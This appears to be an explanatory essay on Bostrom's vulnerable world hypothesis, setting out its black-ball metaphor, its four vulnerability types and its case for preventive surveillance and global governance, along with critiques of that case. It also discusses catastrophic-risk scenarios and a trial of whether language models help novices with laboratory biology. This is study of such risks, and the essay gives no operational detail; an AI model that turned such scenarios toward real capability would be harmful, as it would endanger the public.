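# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for preventive global governance

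## What the vulnerable world hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it polices individuals and governs states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019, while at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The worry is older, and the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* points to a speech that Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945. Bostrom added a typology of the ways in which an invention could cause such devastation. He argues that a general defence would need states that can stop practically anyone from carrying out a grave crime, and some form of global governance that can bind states even where their own security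 is at stake.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, while others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. He thinks their combined effect on people has been overwhelmingly good. The population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, since he sees little sign that anyone has been careful.

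A black ball is defined by its effect on "the civilization that invents it." European ships and weapons ruined many of the indigenous societies of the Americas and Australia, much as a black ball would, but those societies had not invented them. Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as machines.

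He admits that the urn metaphor is crude. Researchers often have some idea of what a line of work will lead to, so he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. Elastic bands join some balls to others, because some inventions lead to others. Many people are also reaching into the urn, in search of money, fame and citations. This last correction probably matters most, because none of them can decide on everyone's behalf to stop.

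### Easy nukes

To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom changes one fact in the history of nuclear weapons. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb could be made by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

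Szilard has to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists will soon have the same idea, so he needs their silence too. Few will stop publishing if he gives no reason, but giving the reason would tell more people how to make the bomb. (The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back their work on fission, with partial success, because some wanted to see their papers in print and others held openness in science sacred.) He can only gain time, since a discovery that took a genius in 1933 will later take only an inventive science student.

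So he goes to the government, as he did in fact, with a letter to President Roosevelt signed by Albert Einstein. In our history, this eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In the imagined history, Roosevelt bans all nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Officials cannot tell the public why, since the explanation would reveal how to make the weapon. We can assume that Roosevelt finds the political support anyway and that the Supreme Court lets the ban stand. Universities then close their physics departments and turn out staff and students, who are curious about what could be so dangerous. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell a colleague to show that they know. Somebody who thinks the ban is wrong publishes the answer on principle, much as the American magazine *The Progressive* fought the Department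 of Energy in the late 1970s for the right to print secrets of the hydrogen bomb. Laboratory staff let things slip, spies carry secrets abroad, and foreign scientists make the discovery independently.

As more people become able to release a secret on their own, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches certainty. If a thousand people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

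Once the method is public, the government can only restrict the ingredients. Before any explosion, this would be as hard to win support for as closing the physics departments, but after a few nuclear explosions in cities, the political will would probably appear. The restrictions would not help very much, because no civilization would give up metal and the other ingredients would be hard to eliminate. The state could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain on the ground for years. It could seize batteries and magnets, but not the ones people had already hidden. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what happens would destroy many cities. The survivors would abandon the rest and live without glass or electricity. The authorities would punish possession of forbidden materials harshly, perhaps by execution on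 the spot, and would pay informants, raid homes and monitor everyone's digital life to find offenders.

That scenario is Bostrom's optimistic version. In his pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb from the scrap. Even then, people remember how to make the bomb, or rediscover it once they can make sheet glass and generate electricity again.

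The story illustrates how much the world's survival of the nuclear age depended on a fact of physics that nobody chose, though it is not evidence that the technology it describes exists. Each measure in the story fails for ordinary reasons that don't require the people in charge to be unusually stupid or malicious.

### The hypothesis in its exact form

Loosely put, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

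Under this definition, a technology is ruinous only in combination with a certain kind of world, whereas a ball in the urn has the same colour whoever draws it. The same invention might be harmless in a world with different institutions, so the hypothesis could be true and civilization could still avoid ruin. Bostrom uses "stabilizing" the world against a vulnerability to mean leaving the default condition far enough, and in the right direction, to keep that vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. Vulnerabilities can also close without any change of institutions, for instance when somebody invents an affordable defence. The hypothesis also includes no date, so a black ball five centuries away would make it true but would give people now alive much less reason to rebuild their institutions around it.

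The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, as described by three of its features.

States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They punish crimes and deter many of them, but their surveillance and interception are not reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to break the law. Bostrom is mainly concerned with acts that more than 99% of the population strongly disfavours, such as murder, which still happens in well-run states that try hard to prevent it. A society can tolerate that failure rate as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

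The capacity for global governance is also limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states or protect what they hold in common, least of all where states believe their vital security is at stake. Scholars of international relations have long used "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic" also covers states' incomplete control over people, and the "semi" reflects his treatment of anarchy as a matter of degree.

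Finally, actors have diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power, status, comfort and convenience. A very few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual, and lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among their possible motives. He claims that in a large enough population, somebody will be willing to take almost any action, however self-defeating. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people today. This is a guess, not a measurement, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because with some weapons one willing person would be enough.

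Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The U.S. Census Bureau projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026 (*World Population Day*, 2026), so 15% is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The nearest economic comparison is the Great Depression, when world output fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

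Much of the literature on catastrophic risk concerns human extinction, and Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that would require an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's future potential. He chose the lower threshold because he wants to ask whether staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic steps needed to leave it. Someone who hates government surveillance might still accept a great deal of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Evidence that a technology could not kill everyone therefore does not refute the hypothesis as he defines it.

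### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what causes the destruction. "Easy nukes" is his model for Type-1, in which some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In this scenario, hundreds of people acting independently would each destroy at least one city. No single bomber could wreck civilization, because carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard even if each bomb were simple to make.

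Ease and destructiveness therefore trade off against each other, as two of Bostrom's variations show. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima. This may well fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability. Groups with money and patience, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001, would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team can spend a year making a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, which does qualify as a Type-1 vulnerability. Suppose that ten such teams succeed over ten years. Ten small nuclear explosions would be unprecedented in peacetime but would kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people, whereas the first team to succeed with the pathogen would be enough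 to pass that number. Bostrom expects that in the default condition civilization would probably last only a few years after such a discovery, and he notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and face incentives to do so. This type doesn't require an apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each Cold War superpower had a fairly secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom imagines instead that submarines are easy to track, a nuclear explosion disables other warheads over a much wider radius, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whichever side shoots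 first then survives more or less unscathed, or at least believes it will, and the other side is annihilated. Two governments that both want peace could still go to war because each fears that the other is about to strike. The scenario may be less remote than it sounds, since Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a time when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

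In Type-2b, a great many actors each gain by doing something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the same emissions cause warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He also supposes that fossil fuels are cheaper, clean energy is more expensive and there is no feasible way to cool the planet artificially. In a note he concedes that complex life might never have evolved on a planet that sensitive, and he offers a less far-fetched variant in which chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, were useful on a far greater scale and heated the climate after a long delay. As in Type-2a, ordinary motives are enough to cause the disaster, even without any fanatics.

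### Castle Bravo and hidden risk

That leaves disasters that nobody intends or foresees. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, realized that an atomic explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth and might conceivably start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test explosion, in 1945, confirmed this.

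Nine years later another calculation went wrong. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. By Bostrom's account the scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, but the bomb released 15. (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.) The scientists underestimated the yield because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would take part in the reaction. According to Brookings, lithium-6 was only 40% of the lithium. The rest was lithium-7, which ended up contributing more energy than the lithium-6 did. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

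These physicists were among the best in the world and had every reason to get the answer right, but they were off by a factor of two and a half. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the mistake had been in the calculation about the atmosphere instead, and the atmosphere could have burned. In this scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", life on Earth would have ended in 1945. The actual miscalculation shows that a careful analysis can leave out something large, though one case can't establish how often experts overlook such things.

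A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk such that, when people discover it, the default outcome is accidental devastation. Bostrom argues that Castle Bravissimo is not a perfect example. Suppose calculations had shown a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would surely have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have decided that a 1% risk to all life was better than a German nuclear monopoly. If the atmosphere had then ignited, it would still have been an accident, since nobody wanted that outcome, but the race would have caused it. Both sides would have preferred that everyone hold off, but neither could count on the other to do so. Bostrom therefore classes a race under known risk as Type-2a, in which powerful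 actors have an incentive to do something that devastates civilization. It differs from other Type-2a cases only in that the devastation is a risk rather than a certainty.

Bostrom distinguishes Type-0 from Type-2a vulnerabilities by asking whether the main actors would still have gone ahead if they had been able to coordinate properly. The vulnerability is Type-0 if they would have, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits exceeded the dangers, and Type-2a if coordination would have stopped them. The two types call for different remedies. More careful study might reveal a hidden risk, but the people in the 1945 example had already done the study and knew the odds. In a note, Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could have the same structure, with a leading developer forced to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a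 more reckless competitor.

Bostrom's cleaner example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment creates a bit of strange matter, an exotic form that converts the ordinary matter it touches until nothing is left of the planet. Physicists have studied this possibility and found the chance completely negligible. Bostrom replies that their analysis is far more likely to be flawed than such an improbable event is to happen.

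### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that if the world is vulnerable, a general ability to stabilize it would require both much stronger preventive policing, which he illustrates with a surveillance device worn by everyone, and global governance strong enough to overrule a state that refuses to cooperate. He accepts that narrower measures can deal with particular threats and even thinks it prudent to begin with them, but argues that they cover only some of the possible black balls, and that nobody knows which one is coming.

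Bostrom concludes from this that there is a pro tanto reason to want these powers, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who puts that probability at 5% has about half as much reason to want them as someone who puts it at 10%. He deliberately does not judge whether the powers are desirable all things considered, so it is a mistake to quote him as recommending universal surveillance. He mentions the main dangers only briefly, among them despots whom nobody can overthrow and a world government that falls permanently into the wrong hands, but he warns readers not to infer that he thinks such objections are weak.

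On paper, Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone abhors and to settle disputes among states where failure would mean devastation. It does not support a world government that sets school curricula or trade policy. It also does not require that the power be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis alone goes, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Most people would want more than that from a global authority, but they would need premises beyond the hypothesis to justify it.

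### Security-only authorities and singletons

World orders with this much power differ in how wide their remit is and in whether anyone can defy them. A security-only world authority is a global institution whose binding powers are confined to preventing war or controlling weapons, with everything else left to the states. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", an AI system that would watch over humanity and delay dangerous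 technology, might also be one. Bostrom also describes a singleton that merely guarantees security in the background and is almost invisible in daily life. The two ideas can therefore overlap, but they are not the same. An agency that inspects arsenals but must give way when a great power expels its inspectors has a security-only mandate but is not a singleton. If the same agency held the only nuclear weapons on Earth and nobody could take them away, it would be much closer to being one, even if its charter covered only war.

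## Is the hypothesis true, and would milder remedies be enough?

Few people would accept powers on this scale if something milder worked as well, but Bostrom argues by elimination that nothing milder would. His hypothesis, as worded, allows four ways to protect civilization in principle. Humanity could restrict technological development, change what people want, police individuals well enough to stop any grave crime, or govern states well enough that none can break an important agreement. Bostrom thinks that restricting technology and changing motives have only limited promise. He also finds gaps in secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and caution, and concludes that only policing and governance could protect the world in general.

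The words "in general" matter a lot because Bostrom wants protection against black balls that nobody has imagined yet. A remedy can fall short of that standard and still work very well against known threats.

### Restricting technology, or changing the order in which it arrives

Bostrom defines technology so broadly that stopping its development would mean stopping almost all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. Giving up particular lines of research makes more sense to him, such as work on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Any enrichment method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier to build bombs, and Bostrom doesn't see how slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that.

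He generalizes the idea as differential technological development, a principle he proposed in 2002. Researchers, funders and governments would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against natural disasters or other technologies. Delaying a weapon can help even if people will eventually develop everything that can be developed, because the defence may then arrive first, or after a shorter gap. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1% chance of catastrophe every month until a defence is ready. Civilization then has about a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe during a five-year gap, and a 94% chance during a six-month gap.

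Scientists sometimes say that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that they are wasting their time if their work doesn't make the discovery happen sooner, and that if it does, even a month's difference could matter.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a similar programme called "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) writes that the two ideas overlap considerably, but he thinks both leave unclear how to align market incentives with their goals. For example, early detection of an epidemic benefits everyone, including people who didn't pay for it, so companies have too little reason to provide it. Nielsen mentions new financial instruments and taxes on technologies that harm third parties as possible solutions. Until some such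 measure works, differential development depends largely on the altruism of researchers and funders.

The urn metaphor also fits protective inventions poorly, because drawing one ball from an urn leaves the colours of the others unchanged. Nielsen points out that the destructive power of a technology depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a place with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and suitable laws, and whether a new pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. A good enough defence could therefore make a ball grey that would otherwise have been black.

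Bostrom answers that differential development can't solve every vulnerability. It fails if defence is far harder than attack for a long time, or if attack keeps the advantage even once technology is fully mature. That seems right, but buying time can still be very valuable. In *Handling destructive technology*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) accepts that solving the problem of keeping AI systems under human control would only be "delaying the inevitable" when it comes to the need for global coordination, but he still considers it high-impact.

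### Changing what people want

Some Type-1 vulnerabilities would need only one willing person anywhere in the world, so persuasion would have to reduce the apocalyptic residual to zero. Others would need hundreds. Bostrom argues that even halving the residual would probably cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10%. By contrast, halving the number of potential murderers would probably prevent about half of all murders.

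The reason is that nobody knows how deadly the technology would be. Suppose N people would use it and each could kill K people. Devastation, counted in deaths, requires about 1.2 billion deaths, so K must be at least 1.2 billion divided by N. Bostrom suggests that if a technology lets an average person easily kill at least a million people, K is roughly as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. This is a flat distribution on a logarithmic scale. The range from one million to 8.2 billion spans about 3.9 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

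Halving N doubles the number of people each remaining user must be able to kill. A doubling is always 0.3 orders of magnitude, so on a scale 3.9 orders of magnitude wide, the chance that K lies between the old threshold and the new one is 0.3 divided by 3.9, or about 8%. Bostrom's range of 5 to 10% corresponds to scales from six orders of magnitude wide (5%) to three (10%).

This is a fall of eight percentage points, and its value depends on where the threshold started. With 1,000 users, halving their number reduces the chance of devastation from 98% to 90%. With ten users, it reduces the chance from 47% to 39%, which removes about a sixth of the remaining risk. Bostrom himself guesses that the residual is more than 8,000 people. If they all acted, each would need to kill only about 150,000 people, which is below the bottom of the scale. Halving their number would therefore not reduce the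 risk, which would start to fall only when fewer than about 1,200 remained.

The flat scale reflects ignorance, since nobody has a sample of such technologies to measure. If deadlier technologies are rarer, the answer changes a lot. Suppose the threshold lies within the scale. If a technology is ten times less likely to reach any given death toll than to reach a tenth of that toll, halving the number of users cuts the risk by about half. If it is only about three times less likely, the cut is roughly 30%. At the other extreme, the technology might let any one user kill everybody, in which case halving the residual doesn't help unless it removes the last willing person. In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), Christiano writes that one person's share of humanity's resources may someday be enough to destroy the world easily.

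The shape of this distribution therefore affects how much risk would be removed by shrinking the residual. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes shrinking the residual by opposing totalitarian movements, which he thinks radicalize many of its members. On Bostrom's assumptions, even a very successful campaign would remove little of the risk, but with a steeper distribution it could remove much more. The campaign might also delay the first attack. If each member of the residual is equally likely to attack in any given month, halving their number doubles the average wait.

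Motives matter more when few people have access to the technology. A new biological technique might at first require expert skills and a specialized laboratory, and screening the staff could then keep it away from destructive people for several years. American institutions already have to vet employees who handle dangerous pathogens. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in such rules. Someone who would fail the screening in one country can look for a laxer one, and the rules mostly cover samples of microorganisms rather than the information and technology that increasingly matter.

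Changing attitudes is even more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, since the actors may be only a handful of states. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is hard, but Bostrom thinks it is easier than changing those of almost every would-be mass murderer.

For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction X of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it if X were zero, and more would as X rises. He guesses that half of humanity would take it at an X of less than 1%, which is under $200 for someone earning $20,000 a year. If people became so much more altruistic that the figure doubled from 1% to 2%, the change would save civilization only if the action saved people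 between 1% and 2% of their income. If it saved them 3%, half of humanity would still take it.

Bostrom's evidence for the low figure is that most people give little to charity. He concedes in a note that they might give up much more to avoid causing harm than to do good. This seriously weakens the estimate, because the action he imagines would cause harm. But even if people would give up more, the remedy would still fail if the technology were profitable enough.

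### Secrecy, deterrence and caution

Secrecy fails in "easy nukes", and Bostrom's historical examples are not much more encouraging. In the 1970s and 1980s, several American agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption. When some scientists later tried to hold back results on avian flu, the public argument over whether to publish may have drawn more attention to the work than quiet publication would have. American law allows the government to keep some inventions secret, and it automatically classifies nuclear weapon designs, whoever comes up with them. Bostrom admits that a successful attempt to suppress information might leave no public trace, so the known cases probably make secrecy look worse than it is. Even so, secrecy in one country can't stop a scientist in another from having the same idea.

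Controlling materials works when they are rare, like plutonium, but not when they are as common as glass and metal. Deterrence can reduce the number of attackers, but it doesn't work on the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they expected to die or be punished for it. If a technology is destructive enough, even being certain to catch every attacker afterwards is inadequate, because the damage would already be done.

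Caution by one government can't remove another's incentive to strike first, and caution by one driver doesn't stop global warming. A careful laboratory might avoid a Type-0 accident, but only if careless ones don't then do the same work. Research into risks helps only if somebody acts on the results, and it can do harm if it shows people how to cause a disaster.

Bostrom's remaining candidate remedy is surveillance that lets a state interrupt an attack in progress. He adds global governance because surveillance within countries would not make them cut emissions or refrain from attacking one another.

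Eliminating the milder remedies one by one shows that each has gaps, but it shows less about what they could do together. Suppose that secrecy, control of materials and screening each stop half of all dangerous technologies from causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, only one technology in eight gets past all three, but if the same technologies defeat every measure, half still get through. Bostrom designed "easy nukes" as a case that defeats them all, and nobody knows what share of possible black balls resembles it. He also claims less for policing than the word "general" suggests, saying that it could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, depending on how long an attack takes to prepare and how visible the preparations are. The comparison is therefore between several partial remedies and one that might cover more cases but has much greater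 drawbacks.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

How much anyone should sacrifice for protection depends on whether there is a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on an early version of Bostrom's paper, noted that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, planes or computers. He had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

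Hanson quotes two others who doubt the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons and found very rapid growth up to the hydrogen bomb. But he found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

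Kelly's version is probably too strong, since one person can now deliberately crash an airliner, although an ancient arsonist could also burn down a crowded town. Sandberg's version is harder to dismiss, because if technology had been steadily putting mass killing within everyone's reach, we should have seen some sign of it by now.

The best reply is that the hypothesis doesn't require a trend, since a black ball could arrive suddenly. Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives," and data on conventional explosives up to 1944 would have supported him.

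Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a nuclear explosion is cheap. Electricity equivalent to one kiloton of yield would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices, while the American B83 bomb cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money, including development and testing. Nuclear weapons stay out of private hands because the material is hard to obtain, and evidently not because of the cost of the energy. In the "easy nukes" scenario, there is a way around that difficulty.

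This answers Hanson on whether a black ball exists, but only partly on how soon to expect one. The lack of a trend is some evidence that small actors are not close to being able to cause mass destruction by any familiar path. It therefore weakens the case for urgent action more than it weakens the hypothesis, which does not specify when a black ball would appear.

Hanson's second worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit extreme cases, and he suspects that planning around unlikely catastrophes may go just as badly. For every extreme scenario that favours more governance, there may be another that favours less, such as a permanent world tyranny, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. He adds that policymakers handled extreme scenarios about nanotechnology badly. Bostrom can reply that he offers only a pro tanto reason for stronger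 governance, which other reasons could outweigh. But Bostrom says little about the dangers of strong governance because he regards them as well known, and Hanson is right to object that somebody should look for unfamiliar dangers as hard as Bostrom looked for unfamiliar benefits.

### How many people would do it, and could they?

Another objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization. Most terrorists use violence to get something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and a ruined world would be no use to them. Governments can sometimes bargain with such groups. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and may find it harder to attract money and competent allies.

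The rarity of the motive is reassuring only while causing mass destruction stays difficult. If only one in a thousand of Bostrom's 8,000 or so willing people has the skill and the means, about eight are left, and fewer if the willing tend to be less capable than average. But eight would be plenty if each could release a pathogen that kills billions, and if a black ball needed little skill, the number would rise back towards 8,000.

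Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known test of how difficult it has been to cause mass destruction. The cult had money and scientifically trained members, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons it sought. It never managed to produce and spread a biological agent that was effective as a weapon, and its attempts are not known to have killed anyone. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, though the attack could have killed far more.

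The case supports both sides. It shows that the apocalyptic residual exists and that its members can organize and raise funds. But it also shows that a determined group with years to prepare can fail at practical work that looks feasible on paper. It is unclear whether a later group would do better with an expert assistant available at all hours.

Hong and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory procedure and troubleshooting. Such tests don't show whether a beginner can get the right advice from a model and follow it in a laboratory. The few earlier hands-on studies were typically short or had ten participants or fewer. In this trial, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices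 to work with or without language models. They registered their plan in advance and had independent adjudicators judge the results. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2% completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

In a trial of this size, those percentages amount to about four people versus five. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better. This rules out a dramatic benefit from those models, but not a near-doubling of a low success rate. The participants were also beginners, so the trial is little guide to how much AI would help a team with trained members, such as Aum Shinrikyo's.

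The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. There seems to be no comparable public trial with 2026 models. The finding is good evidence that models with high scores on written tests had not yet made novices competent in the laboratory. It is only weak evidence about what novices can do with current models.

### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Many people who find Bostrom's hypothesis far-fetched rely on an opposite belief that they rarely state. Nielsen calls it the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition persists. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life, and concluded that societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded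 petrol. He now doubts that this principle can hold forever.

Nielsen deliberately avoided defining a friendly world as simply one that is not vulnerable, and he sees a range of positions between the two. As worded, both hypotheses can be true. If some future technology makes it extremely likely that two billion people will die, but no technology ever threatens to end civilization, the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and friendly in Nielsen's.

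The usual evidence against the hypothesis is that humanity has survived its inventions so far. Suppose, for simplicity, that it has drawn a thousand balls at random and none was black. At the conventional 95% confidence level, this is just compatible with a 0.3% chance of a black ball on each draw. At that rate, the chance of at least one black ball in the next thousand draws would be about 95%. Survival so far therefore shows that black balls are not common, but it can't show that humanity will avoid drawing one over a long future.

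According to a related argument, if some simple process could destroy the world, chance would have set it off already. People use this argument against ice-nine, the fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen finds it reasonable up to a point. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random events have produced only a tiny fraction of them. An adversary who understood water deeply would not search at random. People usually discover weapons through a directed search too, guided by improved theories.

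Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium sand to show how a danger could stay hidden. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because a thin oxide coating keeps the grains stable and carbon dioxide normally smothers flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, any of them could start a fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen admits that he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows why a long, uneventful history might not reveal such a weakness, though it doesn't show that Earth has one.

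Nielsen calls such a discovery a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable way to cause immense destruction. He doubts that anyone can test in the ordinary way whether such recipes exist, since the question covers all possible future technologies and their combinations. People instead rely on intuitions from their own fields. Physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, and may find the idea more plausible than economists do. This uncertainty supports Bostrom's refusal to rule the hypothesis out, but the strength of his case for policing and governance depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

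### Looking into the urn before drawing

Ćirković thinks the difficulty comes partly from the urn metaphor, which makes invention look like a matter of luck, as if we could only prepare for bad draws. He proposes instead mapping possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where players must develop some inventions before they can reach others. Analysts could then mark the branches that threaten civilization, and governments could decide which to avoid.

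Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. The tens of thousands of parts might daunt a driver who knows nothing about engines, but a good mechanic needs only a rough mental map of what each group of parts does and how it tends to fail. He believes technology is especially suited to mapping because engineers build it in steps, each of which they can explain in terms of earlier or neighbouring technologies. Some work of this kind already exists in "exploratory engineering", which studies what known physics would allow future engineers to build.

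An obvious objection is that the space of technologies is too large and tangled to map, and that an invention nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to present knowledge. Ćirković answers with examples of mistaken pessimists. The philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that such examples don't prove mapping is possible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, which seems too generous to his own side. Comte's error shows that experts can be wrong about limits, but a map would have to identify which technologies are dangerous, including those nobody has thought of.

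Bostrom also treats invention as less random than Ćirković suggests. The balls in his urn have textures that hint at their danger, and elastic bands link some of them, so drawing one can pull out others. Ćirković accepts that his proposal could count as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom discusses. If so, it has the same limits. A map prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and an accurate map of easy routes to mass destruction would be extremely useful to the people it was meant to stop. Nielsen compares such knowledge to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. Mapping seems most useful for broad funding decisions, because planners can slow a whole field without describing the dangerous technologies it might produce.

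### Fragility without a black ball

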